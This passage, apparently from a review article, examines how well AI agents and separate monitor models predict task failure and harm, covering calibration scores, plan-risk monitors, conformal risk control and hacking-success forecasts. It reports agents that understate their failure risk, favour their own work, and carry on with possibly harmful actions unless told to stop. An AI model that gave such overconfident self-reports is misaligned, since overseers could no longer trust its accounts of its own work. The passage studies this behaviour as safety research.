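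The models' own written estimates of this risk had an ECE of 0.054 to 0.375, depending on the model and the dataset. ProbGuard, a separate model that uses the probabilities a language model gave to its possible next words, had an ECE of 0.007 to 0.099. In one of the nine comparisons, a rival method had a slightly lower ECE, but its Brier score was about twice ProbGuard's.

ProbGuard's Brier scores, between 0.004 and 0.069, are not comparable with most others because Huang and colleagues compared each prediction with the share of 16 completions in which the outcome occurred, rather than with a single outcome. This removes most of the penalty that even a perfect forecaster would receive for uncertainty.

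The judging program's errors can also distort measurements of small risks. On one dataset, it caught 94.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If the same rates held elsewhere, a true risk of 1% would appear in the data as 6.7%, and a predictor that matched the data perfectly would overstate the risk almost sevenfold.

#### Unsafe plans

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, July 2026) scored the risk of tool-using agents' plans before any tool ran. The predictor is a logistic regression, separate from the agent, with nine inputs such as the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible. On 128 test plans, 103 of them unsafe, Platt scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013. The Brier score fell much less, from 0.051 to 0.041.

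This is weak evidence about real harm because Hossain and colleagues generated the plans and their labels from nine templates, and none of the plans had real consequences. The test is also too small to support such a precise figure. At that Brier score, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an average ECE of about 0.014 or more on 128 plans by chance alone.

The published figures are also inconsistent. A monitor that used only the calibrated score, with a threshold of 0.70, caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, and their errors alone would make the Brier score for the whole test at least 0.045, above the reported 0.041. The reported sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, but the benchmark has 428 plans.

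The score plays a small part in the full system, where fixed rules detect nearly all the unsafe plans. The system uses it mainly to decide whether to block a plan or ask the user when exactly one critical rule has fired. In the test, the score correctly changed 35 plans from "ask" to "block".

#### Damaged images

An agent that repairs photographs provides a more direct test, because software can measure the damage. In *Look Before You Restore* (October 2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues trained a separate network to predict what each repair tool would do to an image. A tool run counted as harmful if it moved the image measurably further from a clean original, even slightly. The test covered 2,147 actual tool runs on 160 degraded images, and about 56% were harmful.

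The predictions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.106 and a Brier score of 0.222. Always predicting 56% would have scored about 0.247, so the network had learned only a little. It ranked a harmful run above a harmless one 73% of the time. Its lowest predictions were too low, since about 30% of the runs it rated safest were harmful. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading a prediction of 0.2 as a 20% harm rate.

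They also used five separate groups of images to look for thresholds on predicted risk that would keep the actual harm rate within a 25% target. The threshold ranged from 0.46 to 0.66 in four groups, and no threshold qualified in the fifth. An operator who set the threshold at 0.25 would therefore have blocked many actions that met the target.

#### Limiting harm without calibrated probabilities

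A controller can limit harm even if it can't trust the probabilities. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, published in April, train a separate "Guardian" model to score each tap or swipe that a phone agent proposes. The training gives harmful examples extra weight in the log score, so the Guardian does best by overstating risk. This causes no trouble, because Feng and colleagues don't read the scores as probabilities. They use a method called *conformal risk control* to set the threshold from $n$ past actions that people or programs have labelled harmful or harmless. It chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

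$$\frac{\text{harmful past actions below the threshold} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on harm. With 999 past actions and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. If the next action comes from the same mix as the past ones, the chance that it is harmful and goes ahead is then at most 1%, however poor the scores are. Poor scores only make the controller block more harmless actions.

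This limit is a percentage of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a 1% limit means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But if the controller lets only half the proposed actions go ahead, up to 2% of those could be harmful. The guarantee can also fail when an app changes its layout or users start asking for different things. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to past actions that resemble current use.

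In tests on 150 harmful tasks in sandboxed phone apps, with harm labelled at each step, the system was much better than the unguarded agents at deciding when to intervene. However, its harm rate was 4.4%, higher than the 3.6% for AutoGLM, an unguarded agent. On 150 harmless tasks, it intervened needlessly only 0.4% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' *CASEL* simulation uses a stricter rule, which aims to limit the average loss among the actions that go ahead, with 90% confidence. Even with 40,000 past actions, the rule could not certify a limit below 1.4%, although the actual average loss was under 0.5%. An operator who wants a strong guarantee about rare harms therefore needs a great many labelled examples.

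### Forecasts of outside events

In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), language models forecast how well other AI agents would do at hacking tasks. The name refers to the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates. Here one model played five different experts, and the forecast was the average of their answers. For two benchmarks, Cybench (20 agents) and CyberGym (23 agents), the panel saw the success rates of all the agents except one and estimated the missing rate. For a third, BountyBench, the panel filled in one missing entry at a time in a table of ten agents and three types of task.

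The ECE was between 0.016 and 0.041, far lower than in most tests of agents forecasting their own success. But the panel had excellent evidence to work from, because it knew how similar agents had done on the same tasks. It also predicted an average over many tasks, which varies less than a single result. The largest error on CyberGym came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Security teams would care most about that case, because they have no record of how a new and stronger attacker performs.

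A benchmark success rate also doesn't measure the risk of a real break-in, which depends on how many attackers try, which systems they choose and what the defenders do. The low errors are good evidence that models can fill gaps in a table of similar cases, but little evidence that they can predict wars, elections or other events with few close precedents.

### Why models misstate risk

The table compares the directions of the errors. The actual rate is the failure rate in the first two rows and the harm rate in the next two.

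| Prediction | Who made it | How researchers determined the outcome | Actual rate | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on coding tasks (Kaddour and colleagues) | Second agent using the same model | Benchmark result | 65–78% | Mostly understated |
| Failure on household tasks (Yang and colleagues) | The acting model | State of the simulator | 41–67% | Understated |
| Unsafe plans (Hossain and colleagues) | Separate regression | Labels from templates | 80% | Unclear |
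| Damage to images (Zhang and colleagues) | Separate network | Measurements of the image | About 56% | Understated when predicted risk was low |
| Other agents' hacking success (*Scalable Delphi*) | Panel played by one model | Benchmark results | Varies by agent | Small errors, largest for an unusually strong agent |

The evidence that agents understate their own risk of failure is fairly strong, since the pattern appears in models from several developers and in two very different settings. But both settings were hard enough that agents often failed. The same models might estimate the risk more accurately, or even overstate it, on routine work where failure is rare. The evidence doesn't show whether agents generally understate or overstate the risk of harm.

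Understated risk can come from a lack of information or from a habit of reporting low numbers. Recalibration helps to distinguish them because it can correct the level of the reports but cannot add information. After finishing a coding task, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average failure risk of 27%, but the actual rate was 65%. Reporting 27% every time would give a Brier score of 0.372, and reporting 65% every time would give 0.228, so the wrong average alone adds 0.144 to the score. Platt scaling removed nearly all of this error, lowering GPT's ECE to 0.01. However, it left the ranking of the patches unchanged, and a successful patch was ranked as safer than a failed one only 58% of the time. GPT's reports were therefore much too low on average, and they also contained little information about which patches would fail.

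In the *CASEL* simulation, recalibration cut ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%. Most of the remaining Brier score came from uncertainty that no recalibration could remove.

GPT-6.1 Terra had the opposite problem in the household simulator. When it listed what it had completed so far, its confidence was higher for a right list than for a wrong one 93% of the time, but its average confidence was too high late in the run. Its confidence scores contained much of the relevant information but needed to be corrected.

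A model may rank risks poorly even when it knows which are greater, because a faulty incentive such as absolute error can erase distinctions between its forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro forecast almost no risk before coding tasks, which could result from such an incentive or from training that rewarded only correct answers. That kind of training left a model overconfident in experiments by Damani and colleagues. Neither Kaddour and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues examined how developers had rewarded these models, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

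Some results suggest that the number a model states depends on more than what it knows. The bug-hunting prompt raised GPT's reported risk by nearly the same amount for good and bad patches. GPT also gave its own patches a 23-point higher chance of success than patches from other models. But favouring its own work can't be the main cause of overconfidence, because Gemini also favoured GPT's patches, by 19 points, and was overconfident about both.

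Agents can also fail to act on risks they are able to notice. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as granting a delivery driver access to a house. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped in 34% of the tasks when told that it could stop at any time, and in 72% when told that it must stop if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Its average safety score, assigned by another language model, rose from 1.46 to 2.22 out of 3. The agents did not state probabilities, but the increase in stopping means that inability to see a problem can't explain all the cases where Claude carried on under the first prompt.

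In the image-repair study, the network was trained with a log score that gave harmful examples a weight of 1.4, which rewarded overstating risk. By the same calculation as for squared error with extra weight on misses, a network that believed the risk was 30% would score best by reporting 37.5%. Yet about 30% of the runs it rated safest were harmful, and it predicted less than 30% for them. The weighting can't explain this underestimate, so the network had probably not learned enough to recognise those harms. An unweighted log score would have been a sounder formula, but it would probably have made these predictions even lower.
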